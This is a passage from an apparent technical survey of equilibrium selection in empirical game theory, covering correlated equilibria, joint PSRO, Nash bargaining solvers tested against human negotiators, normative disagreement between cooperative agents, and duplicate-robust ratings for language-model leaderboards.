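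In Aumann's example with the same Chicken payoffs, the mediator chooses (swerve, swerve), (swerve, dare) and (dare, swerve) with probability 1/3 each. A driver who hears "dare" knows that the other heard "swerve", and gets 7 by obeying or 6 by disobeying. A driver who hears "swerve" thinks the other is equally likely to have heard either word, so swerving gives (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average and daring gives 3.5. Both drivers therefore obey, they never crash, and each gets 5 on average, compared with 14/3 in the mixed Nash equilibrium. The recommendations must be private, because a driver who knew that both had heard "swerve" would dare.

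In general, let $\sigma(s)$ be the probability that the mediator draws the pure profile $s$. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if, for each player $i$, each recommendation $s_i$ and each alternative $s_i'$,

$$\sum_{s_{-i}}\sigma(s_i,s_{-i})\big[u_i(s_i',s_{-i})-u_i(s_i,s_{-i})\big]\ \le\ 0$$

The bracket is what player $i$ gains by switching, and the sum covers everything the others might have heard. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players must decide whether to obey before they hear their recommendation. Each alternative $s_i'$ then needs only one inequality, which covers all recommendations together:

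$$\sum_{s}\sigma(s)\big[u_i(s_i',s_{-i})-u_i(s)\big]\ \le\ 0$$

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria coincide when each player has only two strategies, as in Chicken, because committing to dare changes a driver's behaviour only when the recommendation would have been to swerve.

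### What the payoff table has to supply

Nash equilibrium is by far the most common solution concept in EGTA, but Wellman and colleagues point out that correlated equilibrium applies just as well to empirical games. It is also easier to compute. The conditions for a Nash equilibrium multiply the players' unknown probabilities together. The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear for any number of players, because the unknowns form a single distribution over pure profiles and their coefficients come from the payoff table. A linear program can therefore find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

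The three-bidder auction has 27 pure profiles, so the program has 27 unknown probabilities. Correlated equilibrium imposes 18 inequalities on them and coarse correlated equilibrium imposes nine. Unless all three bidders bid 0.3, their combined payoff is lower than the sum of what each would get by switching alone to 0.3. Everyone bidding 0.3 is therefore the table's only correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium, so a mediator can't help the bidders.

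The linear program has a separate probability for each pure profile, so, like α-Rank's calculation, it becomes very large with many players. A game with twenty players and three strategies each needs about 3.5 billion probabilities.

### The objective selects the equilibrium

The average of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, so a game usually has infinitely many. The analyst chooses one by maximizing something, and the choice of objective matters a great deal. In Chicken, the inequalities require each pure equilibrium to have at least half the probability of mutual swerving and at least twice the probability of mutual daring. All of these distributions satisfy them:

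| Distribution | Both swerve | Row swerves, Column dares | Row dares, Column swerves | Both dare | Each driver's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total payoff | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 5.25 |
| Aumann's example | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 5 |
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 4.67 |
| Strictest | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Maximum Gini | 9/34 | 10/34 | 10/34 | 5/34 | 4.24 |
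| Lowest total payoff | 0 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 3.6 |

Marris, Muller and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers*, proposed the maximum-Gini rule. It maximizes the Gini impurity,

$$1-\sum_s\sigma(s)^2$$

which is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution give different profiles. Like entropy, it is highest when all profiles are equally likely. Maximizing entropy in Chicken gives almost the same result, worth 4.22 to each driver. The Gini version is a quadratic program, for which fast standard solvers exist, and it always has exactly one solution. If that solution gives every profile positive probability, the solver can represent it with at most one number per inequality. In a coarse equilibrium of the game with twenty players, that would be 60 numbers instead of 3.5 billion.

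The maximum-Gini distribution is a strange recommendation for two drivers because it makes them crash 15% of the time, more often than in the mixed Nash equilibrium, which needs no mediator. The rule spreads probability as evenly as the inequalities allow, regardless of how good the outcomes are. This makes more sense in training, where varied opponents are useful.

Maximizing the total payoff has a different weakness, because the total depends on the players' units. If the analyst records Row's payoffs in units half as large, Row's numbers double but nobody's incentives change. Always choosing (dare, swerve) then gives a total of 14 + 2 = 16, while the distribution that was originally worth 5.25 to each driver gives 10.5 + 5.25 = 15.75, so the program selects the equilibrium that Row prefers. The maximum-Gini solution stays the same when a player's payoffs are rescaled. In other games, several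 equilibria can tie for the highest total, and in a zero-sum game all of them do.

The "strictest" distribution makes players lose as much as possible by disobeying. It satisfies the inequalities with the zero on the right of each replaced by the lowest possible number ε. In Chicken this gives a coin toss between the two pure equilibria. A driver loses 1 by disobeying "dare" and 2 by disobeying "swerve", so both still obey if every estimated payoff is accurate to within 0.5. The distribution with the highest total payoff has no such margin. A driver told to swerve expects 14/3 either way, and would gain 0.07 by disobeying if daring against a swerving driver really paid 7.1.

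Players still do best to obey a strict equilibrium when sampling errors are small, but an analyst may also want the selection itself to be stable. In the auction, the maximum-Gini rule gives probability 1 to everyone bidding 0.3. If sampling error has reversed the order of the two payoffs that differ by 0.1, everyone bidding 0.5 is also an equilibrium. A coin toss between the two profiles is then a correlated equilibrium with a Gini impurity of 1/2. The rule must select a distribution with at least that impurity, so it can give everyone bidding 0.3 a probability of at most 71%. For this reason, *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (Marris, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) recommends a larger ε when payoffs are uncertain. With ε above 0.1, the rule can use both profiles whichever of the two payoffs is higher, but some players may gain slightly by disobeying.

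### Training against recommendations

The 2021 paper's main purpose was to extend PSRO beyond zero-sum games. In ordinary PSRO, the meta-strategy solver usually returns a separate mixture for each player. In joint PSRO, it returns one distribution over combinations of policies, so the policies that a learner trains against can depend on each other. There are two versions:

- To find a coarse correlated equilibrium, each player trains one new policy per round. The opponents follow their recommendations, and the learner doesn't know what its own would have been.
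- To find a correlated equilibrium, each player trains a separate response to every policy the mediator might recommend. What the opponents are likely to do depends on that recommendation.

Suppose the solver in Chicken returns the distribution with the highest total payoff. With coarse correlated equilibria, a learner faces a driver who swerves three-quarters of the time. With correlated equilibria, a learner told to swerve faces a driver who swerves two-thirds of the time, and a learner told to dare faces one who always swerves. None of these learners can do better than following the recommendations, so training stops.

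Marris and colleagues prove that each version converges to the corresponding equilibrium of the full game if the solver returns an equilibrium of that type and the best responses are exact. As in the double oracle algorithm, each round either adds a policy or confirms the equilibrium, and convergence takes exponentially many rounds in the worst case. Training a response to every recommendation can double the number of policies each round, so in their experiments they kept only the response with the largest gain for each player.

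The theorem guarantees an equilibrium, but not necessarily a good one. If both players in the stag hunt start with only the policy of hunting hare, joint PSRO stays there, just as ordinary PSRO does. Marris and colleagues acknowledge that the starting policies can determine which equilibria the method can reach.

The experiments tested joint PSRO on three small games, with a limit of six hours per run. Payoffs and best responses were computed exactly, so the results isolate the effect of the solver but don't show how well the method works with sampling error or imperfect training.

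Projected replicator dynamics, α-Rank and the solvers based on correlated equilibria all found policies that could support an equilibrium in three-player Kuhn poker. Their results differed more clearly in a trading game where two players have the same payoff. Each player privately receives one of three items, sends the other a message and proposes a trade. Both get 1 if their proposals are compatible. Every solver that returned an exact coarse equilibrium reached the best possible payoff, while uniform weights and projected replicator dynamics made no progress. α-Rank also did well, although its distribution need not be a correlated equilibrium. This suggests that keeping the policies correlated may have mattered more in this game than using an equilibrium.

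The third game, Sheriff, is a negotiation between a smuggler and a sheriff who can inspect the cargo or take a bribe. The best coarse equilibrium gives the smuggler 13.64 and the sheriff 2.0, while the best correlated equilibrium gives them 0.82 and 0. Joint PSRO found both, but the coarse solver that chose the highest total payoff in each round ended at a worse equilibrium. Maximizing the total in the current table can steer training away from policies that would raise the total later. Projected replicator dynamics and α-Rank, which don't maximize total payoff, reached the best outcome.

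### The value of commitment

Marris and colleagues take the large payoffs in Sheriff as an argument for coarse equilibria. But those payoffs depend on players giving up the right to change their minds. Forges and Ray show how in a game due to Moulin and Vial, who introduced the coarse concept in 1978:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Middle** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
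| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

For Row, Top always earns more than Bottom, and for Column, Left always earns more than Centre. After those two strategies are removed, only (Top, Left) survives, so it is the only correlated equilibrium, and each player gets 3. Suppose a mediator picks each of the three diagonal profiles with probability 1/3. If both players commit to following the mediator, each gets (3 + 7 + 2)/3 = 4 on average. A player who refuses while the other commits gets at most 8/3 on average. The distribution is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, although a third of the time it has Row play Bottom for 2 when Top would earn 4.

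One can reasonably object that a rational player would never play Bottom in that situation, but some players can bind themselves, for example by handing control to a program they can't override. Coarse equilibria also describe the average behaviour of some learning algorithms. If every player uses an algorithm whose average regret falls to zero, the long-run frequencies of play approach the set of coarse equilibria.

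Neither defence applies to a player who hears the recommendation and can still choose whether to follow it. An analyst studying such players should use correlated equilibrium, even if the predicted payoffs are lower. Deleting strictly dominated strategies before solving for a coarse equilibrium partly fixes the problem. In this game, it removes the entire payoff advantage and gives each player a payoff of 3.

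### Payoff ratings

In 2022, Marris and colleagues used these equilibria to rate agents. The payoff rating of a strategy is what it earns, on average, when the mediator recommends it:

$$r_i(s_i)=\sum_{s_{-i}}\sigma(s_{-i}\mid s_i)\,u_i(s_i,s_{-i})$$

where $\sigma(s_{-i}\mid s_i)$ is the probability of the others' strategies given that player $i$ hears $s_i$. In a two-player zero-sum game, using the maximum-entropy Nash equilibrium as $\sigma$ gives the Nash average. But the formula also works for any number of players and any payoffs.

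If the mediator never recommends a strategy, its rating is undefined. In the auction, only bidding 0.3 would have one. Marris and colleagues therefore relax the inequalities slightly and maximize entropy, which gives every profile some probability. They recommend the strictest coarse equilibrium that leaves room for this. In Chicken it is very close to the coin toss between the pure equilibria, but other distributions give quite different ratings:

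| Distribution | Rating of swerving | Rating of daring |
|---|---|---|
| All four profiles equally likely | 4 | 3.5 |
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| Highest total payoff | 4.67 | 7 |
| Maximum Gini | 3.89 | 4.67 |
| Strictest | 2 | 7 |

Under the recommended rule, daring rates far above swerving because, as Marris and colleagues explain, it earns the most when the other driver swerves. But a developer who entered an agent that always dares could not count on getting that payoff of 7. The agent would get 0 against a copy of itself, and a driver who is told to swerve but dares anyway also gets 0. The rating combines the quality of a strategy with the advantage of the role in which the mediator recommends it. Nash averaging avoids this problem because the opponent's behaviour doesn't depend on which agent the player uses.

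The extension to more players lets an analyst treat the conditions of a contest as a player. Marris and colleagues rated football clubs from the 2018/2019 Premier League season in a game with a home club, an away club and a "location player", who scores by correctly guessing whether the home or away club will win. Leicester and Crystal Palace got the top away ratings, although both were mid-table. However, each club hosted each opponent only once, so every estimate of a home club's result against a particular visitor comes from a single match.

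A tennis example has a similar weakness. It rates Djokovic, Federer and Nadal together with a "surface player" who does best when matches are close. The surface player mostly chooses grass, so the ratings depend mainly on grass results, and Djokovic comes first. The method removes the bias toward hard courts, which account for 84 of the 144 matches in the data, but grass is the surface with the least data, at only 12 matches.

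Copies of a strategy can also change the ratings, because maximizing entropy spreads probability over the copies. Marris and colleagues suggest deleting copies before solving, but noisy payoffs make them hard to recognize. Copies do not affect the deviation ratings of Marris and colleagues (2025).

### Who runs the mediator?

Many situations that EGTA studies have no mediator. Rival bidders in an auction, for instance, have no obvious reason to let an outsider coordinate their bids. There is some evidence, though, that people follow a trusted mediator when they have one. Forges and Ray report that the vast majority of subjects in laboratory experiments follow a mediator's recommendations, although it is hard to tell which of several possible reasons explains this.

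Developers of independently built agents must also agree on the distribution in advance, and the agents need a common signal when they play. A rule with a unique solution, such as maximum Gini, gives the developers the same distribution if they all use that rule and the same payoff table. If each developer estimates the payoffs separately, small differences in their estimates can lead to different distributions, as can happen in the auction.

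Some correlated equilibria need only a public signal. Two drivers in Chicken could agree that Row dares when a public coin lands heads and Column dares when it lands tails, as long as each knows which of them is Row. But a public signal can only switch between Nash equilibria, and no such combination gives the drivers more than 14/3 each on average. Reaching 5 or 5.25 requires private recommendations.

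Aumann argued in 1987 that correlated equilibrium doesn't need a mediator. Suppose all players start with the same probabilities for every possible state of the world, including what each of them will do, and then receive different private information. If it is common knowledge that they all maximize their expected payoffs, their choices form a correlated equilibrium from an outside observer's point of view. The argument relies on shared starting probabilities, which separately built agents may not have.

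Nau and McCardle (1990) defend correlated equilibrium with an arbitrage argument. They show that a strategy has positive probability in some correlated equilibrium exactly when playing it doesn't let an outsider make a sure profit from the players as a group.

These arguments support correlated equilibria as a class, but they give no reason to expect the particular one an analyst's objective selects. For two drivers in Chicken with unknown private information, Aumann's theorem implies only that their average payoff will be between 3.6 and 5.25. To predict 5.25, the analyst needs evidence that something in the drivers' situation leads them toward the highest total payoff.

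## Bargaining solutions, 2023–2025

The best correlated equilibrium of Chicken gives each driver an expected payoff of 5.25. If the drivers could sign a binding contract, they could agree to both swerve and get 6 each. Equilibrium concepts exclude this outcome because it isn't stable without the contract. Bargaining theory is about what players would agree to if the agreement were binding. Nash (1950) gave the best-known solution in *The Bargaining Problem*. In *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models*, Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023) built Nash's solution into PSRO and had trained agents negotiate with people.

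### Feasible payoffs and disagreement

A bargaining problem needs two things. One is the feasible set, which contains every combination of average payoffs the players could reach together. If they can bind themselves to a joint lottery, they can use any distribution $\sigma$ over pure profiles, so for two players the feasible set is

$$F=\Big\{\Big(\sum_s\sigma(s)\,\hat u_1(s),\ \sum_s\sigma(s)\,\hat u_2(s)\Big):\ \sigma\in\Delta(S)\Big\}$$

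where $\Delta(S)$ contains all such distributions. The payoff table supplies everything in this formula. In Chicken, $F$ is a four-sided figure with corners at (0, 0), (7, 2), (6, 6) and (2, 7).

A bargaining problem also includes a disagreement point $d$, the payoffs the players receive if they fail to agree. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, stresses that any player can bring about disagreement alone, whereas an agreement needs everyone's consent. Nobody therefore has to accept less than their disagreement payoff.

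### Nash's axioms

Nash did not model offers and counteroffers. He listed conditions that a reasonable solution should meet:

- **Pareto optimality:** no other feasible agreement is better for one player without being worse for another.
- **Symmetry:** if the problem looks the same from both sides, both players get the same.
- **Scale invariance:** changing the units or the zero point of a player's payoffs doesn't change the agreement.
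- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** if some of the agreements that the players would have rejected become unavailable, they still choose the same one.

Only one rule meets all four. It chooses the feasible payoffs that maximize the product of the players' gains over disagreement:

$$\max_{x\in F,\ x\ge d}\ (x_1-d_1)(x_2-d_2)$$

The proof uses scale invariance to choose units in which $d$ is (0, 0) and the product is largest at (1, 1). No feasible point can then have payoffs that sum to more than 2, because part of the line segment from (1, 1) to such a point would have a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set whose edge is the line $x_1+x_2=2$. In the larger set, symmetry and Pareto optimality select (1, 1). By the fourth axiom, removing the extra points doesn't change the choice.

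In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter nine objects without money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. Bill gives up the ball although it is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack. If he kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, which have a higher total but a product of only 56. The solution maximizes the product, so it depends on proportional changes, and keeping the ball would raise Bill's gain by a sixth but reduce Jack's by a fifth.

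### Other ways to divide

Suppose the frontier, where neither player can gain unless the other loses, is a straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 5). If player 1 gets $x$, player 2 gets $5-x/2$. With disagreement at (0, 0), the product $x(5-x/2)$ is largest at $x=5$. If player 1 would get 2 without an agreement, the product is $(x-2)(5-x/2)$, which is largest at $x=6$. Three other rules are common:

| Rule | What it selects | Disagreement at (0, 0) | Disagreement at (2, 0) |
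|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Largest product of gains | (5, 2.5) | (6, 2) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal fractions of each player's largest possible gain | (5, 2.5) | (6, 2) |
| Egalitarian | Equal gains | (3.33, 3.33) | (4.67, 2.67) |
| Utilitarian | Largest total | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |

The egalitarian and utilitarian rules compare one player's payoffs with the other's, so their solutions depend on the units used for each player's payoffs. A small sampling error can also change the utilitarian solution completely. On a straight frontier from (10, 0) to (0, 10), every division has the same total payoff. If an analyst estimates the first corner as (10.1, 0), the utilitarian rule gives player 1 everything, while the Nash solution only moves from (5, 5) to (5.05, 5).

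The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules agree on any straight frontier, but they can differ when the frontier bends. This matters in EGTA because the feasible set grows whenever the analyst adds a strategy. Suppose the payoffs are (0, 0) under disagreement and (0, 10), (7.5, 7.5) and (10, 0) under the best profiles. Both rules select (7.5, 7.5). A new policy then makes (10, 7) possible. Whatever player 1 gets, player 2 can now get at least as much as before, and usually more. But the Nash solution moves to (10, 7), so player 2 loses 0.5, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to about 7.69 for each player. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, rule out such losses by replacing the independence axiom with one that requires a player to do at least as well as before when their opportunities improve in this way.

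Under scale invariance, converting payoffs from dollars to cents does not change the bargaining outcome, but changing a player's attitude to risk can. Kıbrıs imagines the European Union and a candidate country negotiating the tariff that the candidate will charge on EU imports. If both sides' payoffs are linear in the tariff, the Nash solution sets it at half its maximum. If the candidate is more risk-averse, with a payoff equal to the square root of the tariff, the tariff falls to a third of the maximum. Treating simulated profits as payoffs therefore assumes that every player is risk-neutral.

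### Finding the disagreement point

A payoff table doesn't show what happens when talks fail, so the analyst must choose a disagreement point. One candidate is each player's safety value, the most that a player can guarantee whatever the other does. Narahari (2012), in *The Two Person Bargaining Problem*, considers this reasonable because an opponent intent on harm can't push the player any lower. In Chicken, the safety value is 2, which a driver guarantees by swerving. An empirical game can overstate the safety value because the opponent's most harmful strategies may be missing. If swerving were Column's only strategy in the table, Row's safety value would appear to be 7.

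Narahari's second candidate for the disagreement point is the players' payoffs in a Nash equilibrium, which again requires choosing an equilibrium. In Chicken, the mixed equilibrium gives (14/3, 14/3), and both drivers can do better by bargaining. The equilibrium Row prefers gives (7, 2), and no feasible outcome is better for both, so they have nothing to bargain about.

A third candidate is an outside option, such as an offer from another buyer. The analyst must estimate it from evidence outside the game and decide what role it plays. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) studies two models in which players alternate offers. In one they settle because they are impatient, and in the other because talks might break down. As these pressures become very small, both models approach the Nash solution, provided the analyst uses the right disagreement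 point. For impatient players, that point is what they get during the talks, and an option to leave only sets a minimum on their payoff. On the straight frontier, if player 1 gets nothing during the talks but could leave and earn 2, the solution stays at (5, 2.5), because 5 is already better than leaving. An analyst who used the outside option as the disagreement point would wrongly predict (6, 2).

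Players may also try to influence the disagreement point. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to threats. Suppose each driver in Chicken first commits to an action to take if talks fail. Threatening to dare rather than swerve raises a driver's agreed payoff from 6 to 7 if the other threatens to swerve, and from 2 to 6 if the other threatens to dare. Both therefore threaten to dare, and then they agree to swerve. Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, instead lets the rule choose the reference point and the agreement together to maximize the Nash product. In Chicken this also gives a crash as the reference point and mutual swerving as the agreement.

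The effect of an error in the disagreement point depends on the shape of the frontier. On the straight frontier, overestimating $d_1$ by 2 raises player 1's payoff by 1 and lowers player 2's by 0.5. At a corner, the same error may leave the solution unchanged. In Chicken, for example, mutual swerving remains the Nash solution as long as neither driver's gain over the disagreement point is more than four times the other's.

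### Agreements that need enforcement

The Nash solution of Chicken is (6, 6) with any of the symmetric disagreement points above. Each driver could then gain 1 by daring, so the agreement will probably fail unless something enforces it, such as a contract with penalties.

If the players can't make binding agreements, Narahari suggests limiting the feasible set to the payoffs of correlated equilibria. Li and colleagues use the Nash product to select a correlated equilibrium from this set. In Chicken, it selects the one worth 5.25 to each driver, and binding agreements would give each driver another 0.75. Changing the units of either driver's payoffs doesn't affect this selection, but it can change which equilibrium has the highest total payoff.

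Even an enforceable agreement can be unfair to people who aren't players in the game. In the three-bidder auction, everyone bidding 0.3 of their marginal value is both the bargaining solution and the equilibrium. When all three bid the same fraction, the fraction doesn't affect who wins, and each bidder wins goods worth about 73.6 to them on average. If the analysts had allowed bids of 0.1 of marginal value, the bidders could have agreed on those and earned about 66 each instead of 51.5. They would then be a bidding ring, profiting at the expense of the seller, whose payoff isn't in the table.

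### The Nash solver inside PSRO

PSRO accepts any solution concept as its rule for choosing training opponents, as Wellman and colleagues note, so Li and colleagues needed a fast way to compute the Nash solution of a payoff table. The product of gains is awkward to maximize because it isn't concave. Its logarithm is largest at the same point and is concave, so an algorithm that keeps climbing can't get stuck on a lower peak:

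$$g(\sigma)=\sum_i\ln\big(u_i(\sigma)-d_i\big)$$

The algorithm starts with equal probability on every pure profile. At each step it raises the probability of profile $s$ in proportion to

$$\sum_i\frac{u_i(s)}{u_i(\sigma)-d_i}$$

so the payoffs of a player who has gained little so far count for more. It then moves to the nearest set of numbers that form a probability distribution, repeats, and returns the best distribution it has visited.

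In Chicken with disagreement payoffs of (0, 0), each driver starts with an expected payoff of 3.75 because the four outcomes are equally likely. The expression above equals 3.2 for mutual swerving, 2.4 for each pure equilibrium and 0 for a crash. One step of size 0.1 changes the probabilities from 0.25 each to 0.37 for mutual swerving, 0.29 for each pure equilibrium and 0.05 for a crash. Further steps move all the probability to mutual swerving.

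Li and colleagues prove that the error shrinks at least in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$ after $t$ steps, provided every feasible outcome is better than disagreement for every player by some fixed amount. Chicken doesn't meet this condition, since a crash is no better than disagreement. If the disagreement point is the mixed equilibrium's payoff of 14/3, the algorithm can't start from equal probabilities, because they give each player only 3.75 and the logarithm of a negative gain is undefined. A version in which each player randomises separately has no such guarantee, and it can't reach agreements that depend on a shared coin flip.

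The solver was first tested on Colored Trails, a game in which two proposers each offer to trade colored chips with a third player, who can accept one offer. The players then spend chips to move towards a flag. Of the 16 solvers compared, the joint Nash bargaining solver came closest to the frontier on boards held back for testing. It beat the next best by 3 points, a small lead given that one leftover chip is worth 10. In Sheriff, the smuggling game, bargaining solvers reached a much higher total payoff than most others, but other solvers reduced regret more.

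*Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (2024) tried the same substitution with language models that negotiate in different tones. The Nash solution ended on a calm tone in a fruit-trading game and roughly matched the coarse correlated equilibrium in a meeting-scheduling game.

### Deal or No Deal

Li and colleagues ran their main experiment on Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and basketballs. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 for the whole pool. The players take turns proposing a split, for up to ten turns in total. Both get 0 if they don't agree, so the disagreement point is (0, 0).

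The researchers trained over 100 agents and chose five by simulating every pairing and analyzing the resulting empirical game. One had learned by playing itself. The other four came from PSRO: two competitive agents, the most cooperative one and the fairest one, meaning the one with the smallest payoff differences. In the study, 129 people played the agents and 217 played each other, for ten cents a point:

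| Opponent | Human's average | Opponent's average | Average of both | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent | 5.86 | 6.50 | 6.18 | 38.1 |
| Competitive agent 1 | 5.14 | 5.49 | 5.30 | 28.1 |
| Competitive agent 2 | 6.00 | 5.54 | 5.76 | 33.1 |
| Cooperative agent | 6.71 | 6.17 | 6.44 | 41.4 |
| Fair agent | 7.39 | 5.98 | 6.69 | 44.2 |
| Another human | 6.93 | 6.93 | 6.93 | 48.0 |

(The 48.0 is 6.93 squared.) Li and colleagues conclude that the fair agent does about as well with people as people do with each other. The confidence intervals for the average of both players overlap, but the averages leave out games that ran into the two-minute limit, which were 15.2% of the games with agents and 6.3% of those between humans. Counting them as failures would widen the gap. The fair agent also had the largest average difference between the two sides, 1.41 points in the human's favor,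 although the researchers had chosen it for small differences in games between agents.

The study is only indirect evidence for Nash bargaining. None of the five agents used the Nash solver to choose training opponents. The cooperative agent trained against all earlier policies equally, and the other three PSRO agents used maximum-Gini equilibria. But when the cooperative and fair agents searched ahead for a move, they valued outcomes by the Nash product, the product of both players' payoffs. This may be why people did well with them, but the agents differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

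The agents' results against each other show the same conflict between agreement and stability as Chicken. Two copies of the cooperative agent earn 6.67 each, which is the Nash bargaining solution of the five-agent game. But a developer who switches to competitive agent 1 gets 7.19 and leaves the cooperative agent with 4.43. The best reply to competitive agent 1 is competitive agent 2, which is also the best reply to itself. Two copies of competitive agent 2 are the only pure equilibrium, and they earn 5.04 each.

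### When the players disagree about fairness

Even developers who want to cooperate may train their agents to follow different ideas of a fair deal. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, call this normative disagreement. They illustrate it with a game in which both players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones:

| | B | S |
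|---|---|---|
| **B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The utilitarian rule selects (B, B), which has the highest total payoff. The egalitarian rule selects (S, S). The Nash rule selects a shared coin toss between the two, which gives one player an expected payoff of 3 and the other 1.5. Each choice is defensible, but if one agent follows the utilitarian rule and the other the egalitarian rule, they choose different options and both get 0. In a symmetric game such as Chicken, all the rules in the earlier table select the same payoffs, so success there is no evidence that agents could coordinate when the rules select different outcomes.

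Stastny and colleagues tested it on a grid where two agents collect coins, some of which both agents must step on together. The utilitarian norm is to always take these shared coins, which gives the highest total payoff but benefits one agent more. A norm that penalizes inequality sometimes lets the other agent take a coin of its own. Each agent followed one norm and punished what it classed as cheating. On a scale where 1 is the best possible result under one of the norms, two utilitarian agents trained separately scored 0.82 and two inequality-averse agents scored 0.95. A mixed pair scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which agent had which role. The 0.92 probably came from each agent following the norm that favored its partner. In the 0.12 case, the agents could mistake a different norm for cheating and punish it.

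The researchers then let agents accept either norm and switch when their partner was following the other one. In the bad assignment, making one agent flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent it was. But a flexible agent follows whatever norm a stubborn partner insists on. Each developer therefore has a reason to build a stubborn agent, and if both do, the score falls back to 0.12.

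Developers who agree on a norm also need to agree on the disagreement point. Suppose both use the Nash rule on the frontier from (10, 0) to (0, 5), but player 1's developer sets the disagreement point at (2, 0) and player 2's sets it at (0, 0). Player 1 then demands 6 and player 2 demands 2.5. Both demands can't be met, because if player 1 gets 6, only 2 is left for player 2.

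## Ratings that copies cannot change, 2025–2026

On Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, users type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Developers and investors closely follow the resulting ranking. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) explains that the site calculates this ranking by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the votes. These scores predict wins with the same formula as Elo but give old and new votes equal weight. Anyone can submit any prompt as often as they like, and developers can enter several versions of nearly the same model, so both copied prompts and copied models can change the ranking.

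In an example from Lanctot and colleagues, model A beats model B 55% of the time, B beats model C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With one of each model, Elo gives A about a 78% chance of beating C. With ten copies of B, that falls to about 63%, because most games now involve a B and the ratings are fitted mainly to those games.

Repeated prompts have a similar effect, since a model's score is an average over prompts. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, simulated how this could affect model development. Each prompt tested a mix of skills, and a new model could enter only if it ranked first. Under Elo, successive models specialised in whichever skill the early prompts tested most, because improving it raised the average fastest. Under the equilibrium ratings the paper proposes, the models improved across skills.

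### Where Shannon entropy fails

Nash averaging handles copies well in a two-player zero-sum game with a single equilibrium. Its maximum-entropy rule can fail in other games, because a copy can change which equilibrium has the highest entropy. Liu and colleagues show this with a harsher version of Chicken. Both drivers get 0 if they swerve, a driver who dares gets 1 while the one who swerves gets −1, and a crash costs each of them 12. In the mixed equilibrium, each swerves 11 times out of 12. Now give both drivers a second, identical way to dare:

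| | Total entropy with one way to dare | Total entropy with two |
|---|---|---|
| **Mixed equilibrium** | 0.574 | 0.689 |
| **Each equilibrium where one driver dares** | 0 | 0.693 |

A driver who always dares can now choose between the two copies at random, which adds ln 2 = 0.693 to the entropy. The mixed equilibrium gains much less because drivers rarely dare in it. The rule therefore no longer selects the mixed equilibrium, and it can't select one of the other two because they tie.

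The margin is narrow, and with Aumann's payoffs the switch would take 46 identical ways to dare. But the maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium changes with the first copy. With the same payoffs, adding a second way to dare lowers each driver's expected payoff from 4.22 to 3.92.

### A game between models and prompts

Liu and colleagues treat evaluation as a game with three players. A "king" and a "rebel" each pick a model, and a third player picks a prompt. A judge then compares the two models' answers:

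- The king gets a payoff from −1 for a clear loss to 1 for a clear win.
- The rebel gets the opposite, except that picking the king's model always gives the rebel −1.
- The prompt player gets the size of the king's payoff, whether it is a win or a loss.

The prompt player therefore looks for prompts that separate the chosen models. In Nash averaging, the task player looks for tasks on which agents score badly, which may be tasks no agent can do. The rebel's penalty discourages both model players from settling on the same model, which would leave the prompt player with no useful prompts. A model's rating is what the king would gain by switching to it from the selected equilibrium, so the best possible rating is zero.

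To select an equilibrium, Liu and colleagues replace Shannon entropy with affinity entropy, which takes account of how similar strategies are. With the setting they used, it is

$$H_a(x)=1-\sum_i\Big(\sum_j U_{ij}\,x_j\Big)^2,\qquad U_{ij}=\frac{K_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_k K_{kj}^2}}$$

where $K_{ij}$ is 1 if strategies $i$ and $j$ always earn the same and close to 0 if their payoffs differ much. Suppose $n$ exact copies have a total probability of $m$. Each contributes $(m/\sqrt n)^2=m^2/n$ to the sum, so together they contribute $m^2$, just as a single strategy would. The result is the Gini impurity with each group of copies counted once. It is highest when every group has the same total probability, however a player divides that total among the copies.

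This distribution is the starting point $t$ of a path that leads to a Nash equilibrium. At each point on the path, players choose strategies with probabilities

$$x_i(s)\ \propto\ t_i(s)\,e^{u_i(s,x_{-i})/\tau}$$

When the temperature τ is very high, payoffs hardly matter and everyone plays $t$. As τ falls towards zero, players respond more sharply to payoffs. McKelvey and Palfrey introduced such paths in 1995, with equal probabilities as the starting point, and showed that in almost every game the path leads to one particular equilibrium.

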